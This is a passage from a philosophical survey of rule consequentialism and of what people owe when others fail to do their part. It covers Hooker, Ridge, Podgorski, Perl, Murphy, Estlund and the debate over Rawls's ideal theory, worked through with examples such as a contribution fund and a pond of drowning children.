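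Smith found a problem with rules of this kind. Suppose three factories stand on a river, which stays healthy if no more than one of them dumps its waste. Burning the waste does no damage but costs more. The sensible rule is to burn if exactly one of the other two is dumping, and otherwise to dump. If all three owners dump, they have all followed this rule, because none of them could save the river alone. If one dumps and the other two burn, they have also all followed it, and the river is healthy. Since universal acceptance of the rule could lead to either outcome, we can't compare it with other rules by asking what would happen if everyone accepted it. Regan found the same indeterminacy in act utilitarianism, and avoided it by requiring people to find out who else was willing to cooperate.

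It also matters which people reject a code. Podgorski's example is a rule that the wealthiest 10 per cent should give away half their income. If the wealthiest 10 per cent reject the rule and everyone else accepts it, nobody gives anything. If only the poorest 10 per cent reject it, everyone it applies to accepts it. Hooker avoids this problem by assuming that 90 per cent of *each* socio-economic group accepts the code, but this does not settle how the people who accept it are distributed in other ways.

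Suppose 1,000 people belong to 100 copies of the altered fund, and 100 of the people refuse to contribute. If each fund has one defector, all the funds pay out and the members gain a total of $4,500. If 33 funds have three defectors each and another fund has one, those 33 funds pay nothing and the total gain falls to $2,190. In both cases, 90 per cent of the people contribute.

Ridge proposed choosing the code with the best average results over every rate of acceptance from 0 to 100 per cent, which would be Code C. This avoids the arbitrary choice of 90 per cent, though Tobia asks why he uses the mean rather than the median. Hooker and Fletcher object that a single extreme value can decide the result. Suppose one code is worth 100 at each of three rates of acceptance, while another is worth 323 if everyone accepts it and −10 at the other two rates. The averages are 100 and 101, so Ridge would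 require people to follow the second code even if they knew hardly anyone accepted it. Ridge could leave out rates that people can never reach, but extreme values at possible rates would still distort the average.

Hooker and Fletcher also think Ridge's test is too hard to apply. Comparing three codes at every whole percentage would take more than 300 calculations. Ridge replies that people can sometimes see, without calculating, that one code is better than the others at nearly every rate.

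Smith suggested judging each code at the acceptance rate that gives it the best results, which selects Code D. She imagined one generation deciding what to teach the next. A code usually does more good as more people accept it, but persuading the last few may take such harsh methods that it does more harm than good. Each code therefore has its own best rate, and she thought it irrational for the teachers to choose a code that would do less good at its best rate than another would at its own. Tobia objects that a code may be very unlikely to reach its best rate. Code D is a poor choice if the next generation will probably reject it whatever its teachers do.

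Tobia therefore prefers to weight each rate by its probability. If there is a 60 per cent chance that 70 per cent of people will accept the code, and a 10 per cent chance of each other rate in the table, Code D is worth 83 on average and Code C is worth 70. If low acceptance were much more likely, Code C would have the higher average. This is the most sensible way to handle uncertainty about acceptance, but it assumes that each code has a definite value at each rate, and Smith's river example shows that some codes do not.

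Smith gave another reason to doubt that assumption. To work out what happens when some people reject a code, we need to know what they would do instead. Suppose a person can choose among an act worth 100, a self-interested act worth 90, and the act conventional morality recommends, worth 10. One code requires the act worth 100, and a rival code requires the self-interested act. Each code has one follower and one rejecter. Rejecting a code causes guilt, a loss of 5, and if the rejecter visibly breaks the code, disapproval causes a further loss of 25.

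| | Rejecter acts from self-interest | Rejecter follows conventional morality |
|---|---|---|
| **Code requiring the act worth 100** | 160 | 80 |
| **Code requiring the self-interested act** | 175 | 70 |

Which code is better depends on how the people who reject it behave, and Smith saw no principled way to decide what to assume about them. She concluded that her own version of rule consequentialism failed along with Hooker's and Ridge's.

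Parfit proposed following the rules that do best at *every* rate. This avoids choosing a rate and excludes pacifism, which does badly when even a few people are violent. But there may be no such rules. None of the four codes in the table is best at every rate, so his test selects none of them.

### Worlds that one person cannot bring about

Podgorski thinks these proposals misdiagnose the problem with simple rule consequentialism. They all assume that it goes wrong by imagining too much compliance. He thinks the mistake is to judge what one person should do by looking at worlds that differ from ours in more than that person's own actions. If most people in fact reject the code, one person can't bring about 90 per cent acceptance any more than full acceptance.

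The altered fund is a small example of this problem, because contributing has excellent results if seven others contribute and bad ones if only two do. Podgorski makes the problem more extreme by imagining devices that do nothing until some precise condition holds. Take the rule "Do a jumping jack at noon every day". One device will produce immense benefits if everyone follows the rule. Another will destroy the universe if anyone does a jumping jack at noon while others are not following the rule. Since most people in fact ignore the rule, nobody should do a jumping jack at noon. But simple rule consequentialism requires it, or at least allows it, because the results would be wonderful if everyone did it.

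Hooker's version fails if the first device is simply set to go off at 90 per cent. His rule about disasters does not help, because the device could reward only people who accept the jumping rule without exceptions. Ridge's version fails if the device goes off at every rate above 80 per cent, which puts twenty enormous figures into the average. Smith's fails if the device goes off at 100 per cent, which makes 100 per cent the rule's best rate. If several devices reward incompatible rules at different rates, no code can be best at every rate, so Parfit's version selects none.

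Podgorski also imagines devices that nobody's actions could set off. Someone who learned that such a device existed would have no reason to change their plans. Yet the device could change which code has the best results in some imagined world, and so what a rule consequentialist thinks people must do in the actual world. Podgorski finds this unacceptable even when following the code would do no harm.

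Podgorski argues that it would be arbitrary to dismiss these examples by considering only normal worlds, where there are no such devices, since rule consequentialists count the effects of every other machine. Podgorski also argues that the devices only exaggerate something common. *What If Everyone Did That?* (Salomon 2025) gives a less fantastic case. Suppose global poverty would end if 90 per cent of people who could afford it gave to charity. Far fewer do, and the people who run the underfunded charities are so resentful that they do more harm than good with the money they get. Nobody should give to these charities, but Hooker's test seems to require it.

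### The threat of collapse

Rule consequentialists might try to answer the ideal-world objection by giving more weight to what happens in the agent's actual situation. But their theory may then become act consequentialism. Critics raised this worry before the ideal-world objection. They argued that if everyone was following the best rules and some act still failed to have the best results, a rule with an exception for that act would be better. So the best rules would never require anything that act consequentialism did not.

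As Podgorski explains, that argument fails because it shows at most that the two theories agree when everyone follows the best rules. They can disagree when some people do not. If only two others will contribute to the altered fund, "contribute" and "do what has the best results" require opposite actions. This disagreement keeps simple rule consequentialism from collapsing, but it also leaves the theory open to the ideal-world objection.

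The argument is stronger against theories that judge rules by what happens when various numbers of people comply with them. Suppose the best code of this kind requires a member to contribute when only two others will. If what happens in that situation does not count towards the code's value, the code can do extremely well elsewhere and still require something terrible there. If it does count, the code is worse than a copy that differs only in requiring whatever has the best results in that situation. The copy saves the member $5 and does just as well everywhere else, so the original was not the best code. The same reasoning applies wherever a code and act consequentialism disagree.

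Versions of rule consequentialism that judge rules by the effects of people accepting them need not collapse into act consequentialism, because nobody could teach a code with an exception for every situation. But then the benefits of a simple code in other situations can outweigh a disaster in one where others defect.

Some philosophers would accept act consequentialism, perhaps with Regan's additions. Rule consequentialists would not, because they want to explain why some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's example, a sheriff knows that a mob will hang five people unless he frames an innocent person for a murder. If he can get away with it, he saves a net four lives. Rule consequentialists can say that a society is much better off with courts that people trust, and that rules against framing people make such courts possible. One sheriff can neither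 create that trust nor destroy it, so act consequentialists cannot appeal to it in the same way.

Woodard (2007), in *A New Argument Against Rule Consequentialism*, gives the most charitable account of this reasoning. Someone can have a reason to do something because it is part of a good pattern of behaviour, much as a person may refuse to take part in a wrong that will happen anyway. Without an idea like this, it is hard to see why a rule's merits should bear on a single act. Woodard thinks plausible versions of rule consequentialism also recognize ordinary reasons based on the act itself. But he finds their claims about how to weigh the two kinds of reason hard to believe, at least when they judge rules by compliance.

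Podgorski accepts that patterns can matter when they actually exist, or would exist if the person joined in. For example, driving the getaway car is wrong even if the robbers would have found another driver. But Podgorski denies that anyone has a reason to join a good pattern that has no chance of coming about. If such reasons were strong, they would sometimes require people to do terrible things. If they were weak, they would rarely matter, but a device that nobody could set off might still decide what someone should do when their other reasons were evenly matched.

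This reasoning also threatens theories that don't use rules to judge acts, such as the view that people should act from the motives it would be best for everyone to have. It applies to Scanlon's principles if deciding whether to reject one means imagining a world where everyone lives by it. It threatens Korsgaard's reading of Kant because a device could make a maxim succeed or fail in the world where everyone acts on it. She could say that a maxim fails only if it would *necessarily* defeat its purpose, but hardly any maxim would fail that test, since we can always imagine a device that rescues it. Podgorski exempts John Rawls's theory of justice, which judges institutions rather than individual acts. We can reasonably ask how a tax system would work if people obeyed it, as long as we don't conclude that each person should act as though everyone does.

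### Judging rules by their actual results

In *Solving the ideal worlds problem*, Caleb Perl (2021) tries to keep the emphasis on patterns without appealing to imaginary worlds. On Perl's Patterned View, people should follow the sufficiently general rules with the greatest moral value. A rule's value is all the good, minus all the bad, that actually results from acts the rule counts as right. A rule in favour of fair trials gets credit for the trust that fair trials have produced. A rule in favour of framing people gets credit for the lives that frame-ups have saved, which Perl assumes is a much smaller good. On this view, fair trials are therefore right, even for a sheriff who could save four lives by framing someone.

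The rules have to be general because otherwise the best one might be "everyone else must hold fair trials, but I may frame people". Generality also lets the view cover things that have never happened. Nobody has ever tortured a dinosaur, but the view can still condemn doing so, because a general rule in favour of torture would be responsible for a great deal of actual suffering. On the Patterned View, the peace that would exist if everyone were a pacifist doesn't count in favour of pacifism, but the people whom self-defence has saved do count in favour of a rule that permits it.

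Critics reply that the Patterned View still faces the ideal-world objection. In one example, two game show contestants each press a green or a red button to win money for a life-saving charity. They save many people if both press green, fewer if both press red, and nobody if they press different buttons. Every previous pair has pressed green, so pressing green has saved a great many lives. Your partner now announces, truthfully, that he will not press green. You should obviously press red, but the Patterned View seems to imply that you should press green.

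Perl could say that this rule is not general enough, and that the right rule is to choose the greater benefit. But critics can then make the same objection using a rule that Perl wants to keep. Suppose two judges are sentencing a group of criminals. If both decide the cases properly, the sentences will be just, and if both decide at random, they will be moderately unjust. If the judges disagree, the cases go to an appeal court that hands down extremely unjust sentences. Now suppose one judge refuses to decide the cases properly. The Patterned View's support for fair trials then seems to lead the other judge to bring about the worst result.

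A conditional rule such as "press green, unless your partner presses red" does better, because the successes count in its favor and it avoids the failures. But suppose that years later somebody builds a device that causes a catastrophe whenever anyone follows that rule, and somebody does follow it. If future results count, as Perl seems to intend, the catastrophe counts against the rule today, even though following it now would be harmless. The critics conclude that patterns in the real past or future can be just as far beyond one person's control as those in imaginary worlds, so imaginary worlds are not the source of the problem.

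One clear advantage of the Patterned View is that it avoids Smith's indeterminacy. What people actually did is a definite fact, even when a rule could have led them to do several different things. But relying on actual results creates another problem. Most of the harm from an affair comes when someone discovers it, so a rule that permitted only undiscovered affairs might have good results. The requirement that rules be general might exclude such a rule, but Perl leaves open exactly how general they have to be.

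Perl (2023), in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, later defended the approach by distinguishing two kinds of ideal-world objection. The philosopher Gideon Rosen had imagined a gremlin who will cause havoc if everyone ever agrees on any moral code except that of Roman aristocrats under Caligula, which lets people beat their slaves. People never all agree, so the gremlin does nothing. Yet universal acceptance of the Roman code would have the best results, so simple rule consequentialism permits people to beat their slaves. Perl accepts that this is a serious objection to theories that use imaginary worlds, since a gremlin who never does anything can't change what is right.

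Suppose instead that the gremlin is active and causes a new disaster for each person who rejects the Roman code. Most of us are certain that beating slaves would still be wrong, which counts against theories that judge rules by their actual results. Perl thinks this objection begs the question. Comparing how different rules affect a society takes something like a development economist's expertise, which most people lack. So if rule consequentialism is true and ordinary moral judgments are reliable, their reliability must come from something other than such comparisons. Perhaps they reflect what communities have learned over many generations. In that case, they are a poor guide to a world with gremlins, which no community has experienced. Our certainty about the gremlin case would be like the illusion that a pencil in a glass of water is bent, which persists even when we know it is straight.

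This defence weakens the usual argument for rule consequentialism, which is that the theory fits people's considered moral judgments. Many of those judgments are about invented cases, so if judgments about strange cases are not evidence, the argument loses some of its support. Perl admits that rule consequentialists still have to explain, and may not be able to explain, how people who cannot compare the effects of rules can make reliable moral judgments at all.

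### Keeping the question for free riders

Another response is to stop deciding everything by what would happen if everyone did the same. *Act and Rule Consequentialism*, for example, uses ideal rules only to identify virtues. Salomon suggests that "What if everyone did that?" expresses the specific objection that a person is making an unfair exception of themselves.

Salomon's main example is a person who drops litter in a neighbourhood that others keep clean. One piece of litter hardly matters, so neither act consequentialism nor a theory based on individual complaints seems to explain why this is wrong. But Salomon argues that the unfairness of the act is itself bad, and that those whom it treats unfairly can complain about it. We can therefore condemn littering without choosing all our rules by imagining that everyone follows them. Likewise, in the altered fund, a member who keeps the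 $5 while the other nine pay is taking advantage of them, but a member who keeps it because nobody else is paying is not. This argument doesn't support pacifism, since someone who defends a child against a murderer isn't relying on other people to be peaceful.

Salomon's test is whether disaster would follow, or people would lose an important public good, if everyone did the same thing in the same circumstances. The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky had objected to such tests with the example of a farmer who wants to become a dentist. If every farmer became a dentist, people would starve, but she does nothing unfair by changing careers. Salomon replies that the circumstances matter. If many of her neighbours enjoy farming, everyone could follow their ambitions without causing a famine. If they all hate it and stay only because somebody has to grow the food, they can reasonably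 ask why she should be the one to leave.

The reply depends on describing what she does as following her ambitions rather than becoming a dentist, so Salomon has to explain why that is the right description. Kantians face the same difficulty when they decide what a person's maxim is. Podgorski's devices may also cause trouble. If a machine were set to destroy the world when everyone whistled at noon, one person whistling alone at noon would fail Salomon's test, although this harms nobody and takes advantage of nobody. It would be simpler to ask whether a person is benefiting from sacrifices that others have made and that she refuses to make, since this doesn't require imagining what would happen if everyone did the same.

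## Working out what you owe when others do not do their part

A member of the fund who keeps $5 because nobody else is paying isn't taking advantage of anyone. But keeping the money may still be wrong, because somebody may still need it. What a person owes depends on how the others' defection has changed the situation, which can happen in three ways.

When others do not do their part, a person's own part can become more expensive. Suppose ten members of a group are raising $50, or $5 each, to treat a sick stranger. If five refuse, the rest can still buy the treatment for $10 each. If nine refuse, the last member has to pay the full $50 or let the stranger go without.

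Defection by others can also make a person's part useless. The altered fund pays out nothing unless at least eight people contribute, so if three refuse, the other seven would waste their money by contributing.

Finally, defectors can exploit the people who do their part. If three members of the original fund refuse to pay, the others' contributions cost no more than before and do just as much good. But each defector gains more from the fund than each of the seven people who paid.

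### Ten children and ten adults

In 1972 the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer argued that anyone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss a version with ten children in the pond and ten adults beside it, any of whom could rescue all ten children. Suppose each adult ought to rescue one child, but nine walk away. How many children must the tenth adult rescue?

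On what Kugelberg and Stemplowska call the makes-no-difference view, the remaining adult must do whatever she would have to do if a falling tree had blocked the other nine from reaching the water. Act consequentialists accept this view because they compare the results that are still possible, and don't care why the other adults are missing. Their absence can still matter, since one person may be more exhausted by ten rescues than ten people would be by one each, but it would matter in the same way if a tree had kept them away. People who reject consequentialism can accept the view too. They usually think nobody has to make a very large sacrifice to save others, but ten trips into a shallow pond are a small sacrifice compared with ten lives.

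L. Jonathan Cohen, Liam Murphy and David Miller have defended versions of the opposite view, that each person owes only a fair share of the burden. On this view, other people's defection may change how she should do her part, but it does not oblige her to take on more than that share.

Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, argues that utilitarianism is flawed because it makes unfair demands on the people who comply with it, not because it demands too much in general. He thinks each of us has an individual duty not to harm others, but that everyone who can help shares a collective duty to do so. Each person must do a fair share of the helping, but nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone complied.

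Murphy's limit would greatly reduce what people in rich countries owe the very poor. Berg (2015), in *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, explains that Singer thinks we should give up anything less important than the harm we could prevent by doing so. A $4 coffee is less important than a life, so the money should go to charity, and so should the next $4, until giving more would harm the giver nearly as much as it helped anyone else. Because many people give little or nothing, those who follow Singer's principle have to give far more than if everyone followed it. Murphy would let them stop at the lower amount.

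Miller (2013) defends the fair-share view in *Taking up the slack?* by appealing to responsibility. He considers cases in which many people could avert a harm by acting together and could divide the work fairly. He thinks we should not treat those who refuse as natural obstacles, like fallen trees, because they are responsible for what they fail to do, and that it would therefore be wrong to pass their share on to people who have done their own. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that we do not usually refuse to help victims just because somebody else is responsible for their trouble. If a mugger leaves a man bleeding in the street, the mugger ought to get him to hospital, but a passer-by still has to call an ambulance.

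### Working out the shares again

One of Kugelberg and Stemplowska's two objections to fixing each person's share once and for all is that any moment chosen for fixing it would be arbitrary. Suppose one adult reaches the pond at 10.05, another arrives twenty seconds later, and others keep coming. A child's share of help would then depend on when somebody counted the adults.

The other objection, which they credit to Victor Tadros, is that a fixed duty would remain even when nothing was left to do. If one adult quickly saves all ten children without sacrificing anything, the other nine adults would apparently each still have a duty to save one child. Murphy could say that the duty lapses because nobody can fulfil it any more. But then what each person owes already depends on what others have done, and it is hard to see why it should shrink when others do more than their share but never grow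 when they do less.

A natural alternative is to keep fair shares but recalculate them whenever somebody drops out. The table compares the two approaches.

| Adults who stay | Children each must save if shares are fixed | Children who drown | Children each must save if the adults recalculate | Children who drown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

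Fixed shares do even worse when the group is raising money for a single $50 treatment. If five members drop out and the other five each pay their original $5, they raise $25 and cannot buy the treatment. Under recalculated shares, each of the five owes $10, which is enough.

When only one person is left, recalculating gives the same answer as the makes-no-difference view, so she can no longer appeal to fairness to avoid a heavy burden. Anyone who thinks there is a limit to what she must do needs another argument for it. Tadros identified and criticised a compromise, under which people must sometimes do more than their fair share because others defect, but less than if an accident had caused the same problem.

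### Emergencies, and how much unfairness matters

Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that neither Murphy nor Miller holds that the tenth adult may save one child and go home, a conclusion that would make the fair-share view seem monstrous. They read Murphy as thinking that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, though it would apply to recurring ones.

Other readers take Murphy to be less accommodating. Berg imagines two adults, Andrew and Bethany, and two drowning children. Andrew saves one child, and Bethany walks away. According to Berg, Murphy admits that his principle does not oblige Andrew to save the second child, but says that leaving her to drown would show an appalling character. Berg replies that it would be hard to explain what was appalling about Andrew if he had done everything he ought to. Her objection is persuasive, since it's much easier to say that he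 would be callous because he ignored a duty.

In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, Miller argues that a person in danger has a right to be rescued, so the duty to rescue is one of justice that others may enforce. For example, someone who can't swim may threaten to throw a strong swimmer's expensive camera into the sea if he won't help a drowning bather. When there are several possible rescuers, justice requires each to do only a fair share. If some refuse, the others have a reason to do more, and sometimes a duty to do so, but that duty is humanitarian rather than one of justice.

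This saves the children, but it leads to an odd result at the pond. The last adult owes one child rescue as a matter of justice and would be helping the other nine out of humanity, though all ten are in the same danger and nothing determines which child has the stronger claim. Miller could correctly reply that the other nine have claims of justice against the adults who left, but those claims would do little to help them while they are still in the water.

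Murphy also denied that a principle requiring people to do more when others do less is unfair in the standard sense, since it applies equally to everyone. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, disagrees. He imagines a warden who promises a prisoner extra rations for a month of extra work and then demands a second month. This is unfair to the prisoner even if the warden treats every prisoner the same. Horton thinks it is likewise unfair to make people do more than their share of a common task because others won't do theirs.

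But Horton also argues that if the objection is about fairness, we should expect it to get stronger as the extra burden grows. When the burden is only wet clothes, the objection is too weak to outweigh a child's life. When the burden is large enough, the objection may be decisive, even if other people would benefit greatly. This seems the best way to understand fair shares, because it explains why paying $10 instead of $5 for a stranger's treatment is reasonable to ask, while a lifetime of large sacrifices for people who won't make any may not be. Horton does not say how large the burden has to be, and probably no general principle could.

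Berg reaches a similar position by drawing on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought we have several basic duties, including keeping promises, showing gratitude, improving ourselves and helping others. Which duty matters most depends on the situation. When many people refuse to help, more need goes unmet, so the duty to help outweighs the others more often. But it does not always outweigh them, so Ross's view need not be as demanding as Singer's.

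Berg also points out that when some people do not do their part, the unfairness has to fall on somebody. Either those who help do too much, or those who need help get too little. In the pond case, either one adult does more than her share of the rescuing or nine children drown, so it is easy to decide who should bear the unfairness.

Defectors aren't excused when someone else does their part. A student who stays up until two in the morning to finish a group project can still resent the classmates who left it to her. *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* argues that such resentment is justified when people who don't contribute treat contributors unfairly. They do so if they culpably fail to respond to reasons for helping, such as drowning children or overworked rescuers, and so leave burdens that contributors have to take up. They may also owe compensation to the people they failed.

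Wrongdoing matters less when we decide whom to help. Suppose a man deliberately infects five people with rabies using a sick dog, and five others catch the disease from an infected dog they come across by chance. Kugelberg and Stemplowska, who borrow the case from Tadros, think all ten should have an equal chance of prompt treatment, even though the first five were also wronged.

### Two doctors who stay away

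Recalculating shares does not help when one person's part is useless without somebody else's. In *Precis of Utopophobia*, Estlund (2020) describes a patient who will die, though not painfully, unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. If Slice operates and nobody stitches the wound, the patient will die in agony. Both doctors go off to play golf, and each would have done so whatever the other did.

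Slice should not have operated, because nobody was going to stitch the wound. Patch should not have come to stitch, because there was no wound. Yet many people feel that the doctors have wronged the patient. Estlund points out that the following three claims cannot all be true:

- It is morally wrong if the patient is left to die.
- If something is morally wrong, some agent had a duty to act differently.
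- Neither doctor had a duty to act differently.

He rejects the second claim. He thinks morality can contain a *plural requirement*, which applies to a combination of acts by different people without being any one person's duty. Here it means that Slice must operate if Patch will stitch, Patch must stitch if Slice operates, and it ought to be the case that Slice operates and Patch stitches. The first two conditions are not enough, because the doctors satisfy them even when both play golf. The third explains what has gone wrong, but it relies on an "ought" that applies to no one in particular, and it is hard to say what such an "ought" means.

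We could also blame each doctor for being unwilling to help even if the other had been willing. Regan's co-operative utilitarianism leads to a similar verdict, since it requires people to find out who else is willing to cooperate and then do their part with them. This explains much of what seems wrong, and it gives the doctors something useful to do, such as telephoning each other. But Estlund is inclined to think that no account based on individual duties can succeed. Given that Patch was going to play golf anyway, Slice's unwillingness made no difference to the patient, and vice versa, so blaming their attitudes does not quite explain why it was wrong that the patient died.

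The members of the altered fund can be in the same position. If none of the ten is willing to pay, each can truthfully say that a lone contribution would have been wasted. Whether or not we accept plural requirements, a member who tried to recruit seven others has a much better excuse than one who was glad to have a reason to keep the money.

### Treating your own defection as a fact

People can reasonably treat other people's choices as facts to work around, but it is more suspicious when they treat their own choices this way. Estlund discusses Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. He could write it, but he won't. Since accepting and not writing would make things worse, perhaps he ought to decline.

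Estlund calls a requirement *concessive* if it applies only because somebody is doing wrong. The professor's duty to decline is concessive, since it would disappear if he were going to write the review. His duty to accept and write applies whether or not he will fulfil it. So by declining he makes the best of his failing, but he still hasn't done what he ought to do. Similarly, fund members who know they will not pay may be right not to promise the money, but not promising doesn't excuse them from paying.

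G. A. Cohen made a related criticism of John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities of income and wealth are just if they are necessary to make the worst-off people as well off as possible. Many readers take this to allow high salaries for skilled workers who would not do especially useful work without them. Cohen replied that if those workers could do the same work for less, the inequality is necessary only because they insist on it. A government may have to pay them, much as a family may have to pay a kidnapper, but the kidnapper can't justify the ransom by pointing out that the family has to pay it.

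Many ordinary duties are concessions to other people's wrongdoing. Estlund (2017), in *Prime Justice*, gives the example of having to lock a borrowed bicycle because there are thieves. Similarly, we should not pass on a secret even to one person, because there are gossips. These rules would be pointless if everyone behaved well, but Estlund stresses that following them can be fully right.

### Paying while others take advantage

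In the original fund, contributing is just as useful when others exploit it, since every $5 still buys $10 of benefit. Whether being exploited releases a person from a rule depends on whom the rule is meant to benefit. Defensive violations, which Kavka thought Hobbes's laws of nature permit, are easiest to justify when they affect only the person who broke the rule first. If one of Hume's farmers refuses to help with his neighbour's harvest, the neighbour owes him no help in return, because the help was supposed to be an exchange.

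Larger groups are different because they usually include some people who have done their part. H. L. A. Hart and Rawls defended a principle of fairness, roughly that people who benefit from others' contributions to a shared scheme owe those others a contribution in return. Suppose six members of the fund have paid, three have refused, and the tenth is still deciding. He has already gained $6 from the six who paid, and the three refusals do not cancel what he owes those six.

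He can object that he cannot repay the six without also rewarding the three, since his $5 would bring $1 to each member. That is a good reason to exclude the defectors or make them pay, if the group can do so cheaply, but a poor reason to withhold $6 of benefit from the six who did their part. His objection gets stronger as the number of contributors falls. If only one other member has paid, he has gained $1 and would be $4 worse off by contributing, so it would be harder to say that he was unfairly living off others' efforts.

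Some rules also protect people outside the group. Murphy limits his argument to duties to help, and thinks that each person has a duty not to harm others, whether or not anyone else does the same. A man who has been robbed may not make up his losses by robbing somebody else. A cyclist who dopes because he believes all his rivals do could say that he is not taking unfair advantage of them. But he is still deceiving the spectators, and he might be wrong about a rival like Christophe Bassons, who refused to dope.

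Even when a person should go on contributing, defectors are in a bad position to insist on it. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss an international organisation that can force states to admit refugees, though its members have refused to admit any themselves. It seems wrong of them to coerce another state instead of doing their own part. But that state also has a duty to the refugees, so it may not be entitled to resist. A similar problem could arise if the three defectors tried to make the tenth member pay. He could fairly call them hypocrites, but he might still owe the other six his contribution.

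### Whether it helps to imagine a just society

So far, the answers have depended on details such as how many people are left and what their contributions will achieve. Rawls thought it was also worth asking what things would be like if everyone did what they should. He called the study of justice under full or nearly full compliance *ideal theory*, and left noncompliance to *non-ideal theory*. Critics often say that Rawls simply assumed full compliance, but Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that he also asked whether real people could sustain it.

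Rawls thought ideal theory could show which injustices are most urgent, since the worst ones depart furthest from perfect justice. He thought it could also give us something to aim at when we choose between reforms.

The theorem of the second best, from economics, is a problem for the idea that we can judge urgency by distance from the ideal. If we can't meet one condition of the best outcome, it may no longer be best to meet the others, so we have to work out what to do in each new set of circumstances. In Estlund's example, the ideal treatment is two pills, but only one is available. Taking it looks closer to the ideal than taking neither, but it makes the patient feel worse.

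The altered fund shows the same thing.

| Members who contribute | Total gain for the group |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 4 | −$20 |
| 7 | −$35 |
| 8 | $40 |
| 10 | $50 |

With seven contributors, the group is much closer to full compliance than with none, but it is worse off than at any other level. Estlund describes a similar problem for a whole society, which ought to build certain institutions and comply with them. If people would not comply, it may be better not to build them. A benefits system that relies on honest claims could be the best one for a country where people are honest but a bad one where cheating is widespread.

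Rawls admitted that his idea about urgency was "extremely rough" and that people would have to rely heavily on intuition to measure departures from the ideal. Utilitarians have less trouble with this because they can always say that more happiness is better. But they too have to check whether a policy that would produce the most happiness if everyone complied will still work when some people cheat.

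Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that we can tell whether one reform would be better than another without knowing what a perfectly just society would be like. In the same way, he thought, we can decide whether a Dalí is better than a Picasso without knowing that the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world.

Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that the ideal can matter when a choice affects which reforms are possible later. Suppose a government can improve education by having private schools share resources with state schools, or by having state schools spend less on buildings and more on teachers. Both reforms would help children now, but if an ideal system would have no private schools, the first may make that system harder to reach.

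The altered fund also gives some support to having a target. If five people contribute, a sixth contribution makes the group $5 worse off, so someone who looked only at the next step would advise against it. But it could be worth making if two more people are about to join, because the fund starts paying out at eight. Sen could answer that this only requires comparing eight contributors with five, without knowing whether ten would be better still. That seems right. People need to look beyond the next step, but they don't always need to know which outcome is best.

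Full compliance can also provide a benchmark. Suppose a country delays its climate reforms because some people will not cooperate, and others suffer as a result. To say how much damage the uncooperative people have done, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened if they had done their part. Sen could invoke the theorem of the second best and say that it doesn't follow that we should make them pay, since doing so might not improve things now. Kugelberg and Stemplowska agree, but they argue that we should at least consider making them pay, and that to do so we need to know who failed to do what.

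Berg thinks that we need an ideal to make sustained progress, but that people will not agree on a complete one. She proposes that they work together on an incomplete ideal and let it guide them. Her proposal is more modest than Rawls's and easier to defend against Sen, since people who disagree about what a perfect society would look like may still agree that it would not contain certain injustices.

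### Standards that nobody will meet

*Justice in Theory and Practice* divides the debate into three camps. Philosophers in the first think a theory of justice should guide political action and that reflecting on a just society helps it do so. Those in the second, such as Sen, doubt that such reflection helps much. Those in the third, including Estlund and G. A. Cohen, deny that the purpose of a theory of justice is to guide action.

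Estlund defends standards that no society is likely to meet, and he thinks understanding justice can be worthwhile for its own sake, as understanding higher mathematics or cosmology is. Suppose Bill dumps his rubbish because he is too selfish to take it to the kerb. He is able to take it there, so his selfishness does not excuse him. If everyone else in the world were just as selfish, Estlund would say the same of each of them. So a rule is not too demanding just because people will defect, even if defecting is human nature.

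Estlund also doubts that we can define justice by making allowances for how badly people will behave. We would have to decide how much selfishness or bigotry to allow for, and any level above zero would be arbitrary. Hooker's critics made much the same complaint about his choice of 90 per cent. The problem does not arise when someone has an actual decision to make, because then the relevant amount of wrongdoing is the amount that exists. Estlund accepts this, and does not claim that we must know what perfect justice is before we can decide what to do in an unjust society.

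In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick and Herbert Spencer had a similar argument about morality as a whole. Spencer thought we should first study how perfectly moral people would behave, just as students of mechanics begin with perfectly rigid levers. Sidgwick replied that we could not work out the rules of a society of such people, and that the rules might not help us much even if we could. Sidgwick has the stronger argument about practice. Engineers can usually correct for a lever that bends slightly, but one person's defection can make another person's contribution useless.

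### Keeping ideals in bad conditions

Christine Korsgaard and Tamar Schapiro have suggested another role for ideal theory. They think the values of a just society should influence what we do even when we can't act as we would in one. Korsgaard, who thought it permissible to lie to the murderer at the door, argued that citizens facing injustice should prefer civil disobedience to violence. She thought this partly because violence is bad in itself and partly because civil disobedience expresses the democratic principles of the society they hope to create.

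This idea is attractive because it explains how people can adapt to defectors without becoming like them. Besides weighing lives against effort, the tenth adult at the pond can insist that the others were wrong to leave and ask them to do their part next time.

But we may not need to imagine full compliance to know what these values are. Alan Hamlin and Zofia Stemplowska distinguish the study of ideals, meaning what we value and why, from the study of which acts and institutions would best realise those values. Someone can value honesty, equality or democracy and ask what it requires among liars, bigots or tyrants without first describing a country without such people. Specifying a value may still involve thinking about what it would take to realise it, so the two studies overlap.

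Kugelberg and Stemplowska distinguish describing a society in which everyone obeys every moral rule from asking what would happen if everyone followed the particular rule under discussion. Even a theory designed for people who often defect has to answer the second question because, "after all, they might just do it". Suppose someone notices that most people refuse to help pay for the stranger's $50 treatment, and therefore proposes that each member pay the whole $50. That may be good advice if only one member is willing to pay, but if all ten follow it, they will pay $500 in total.
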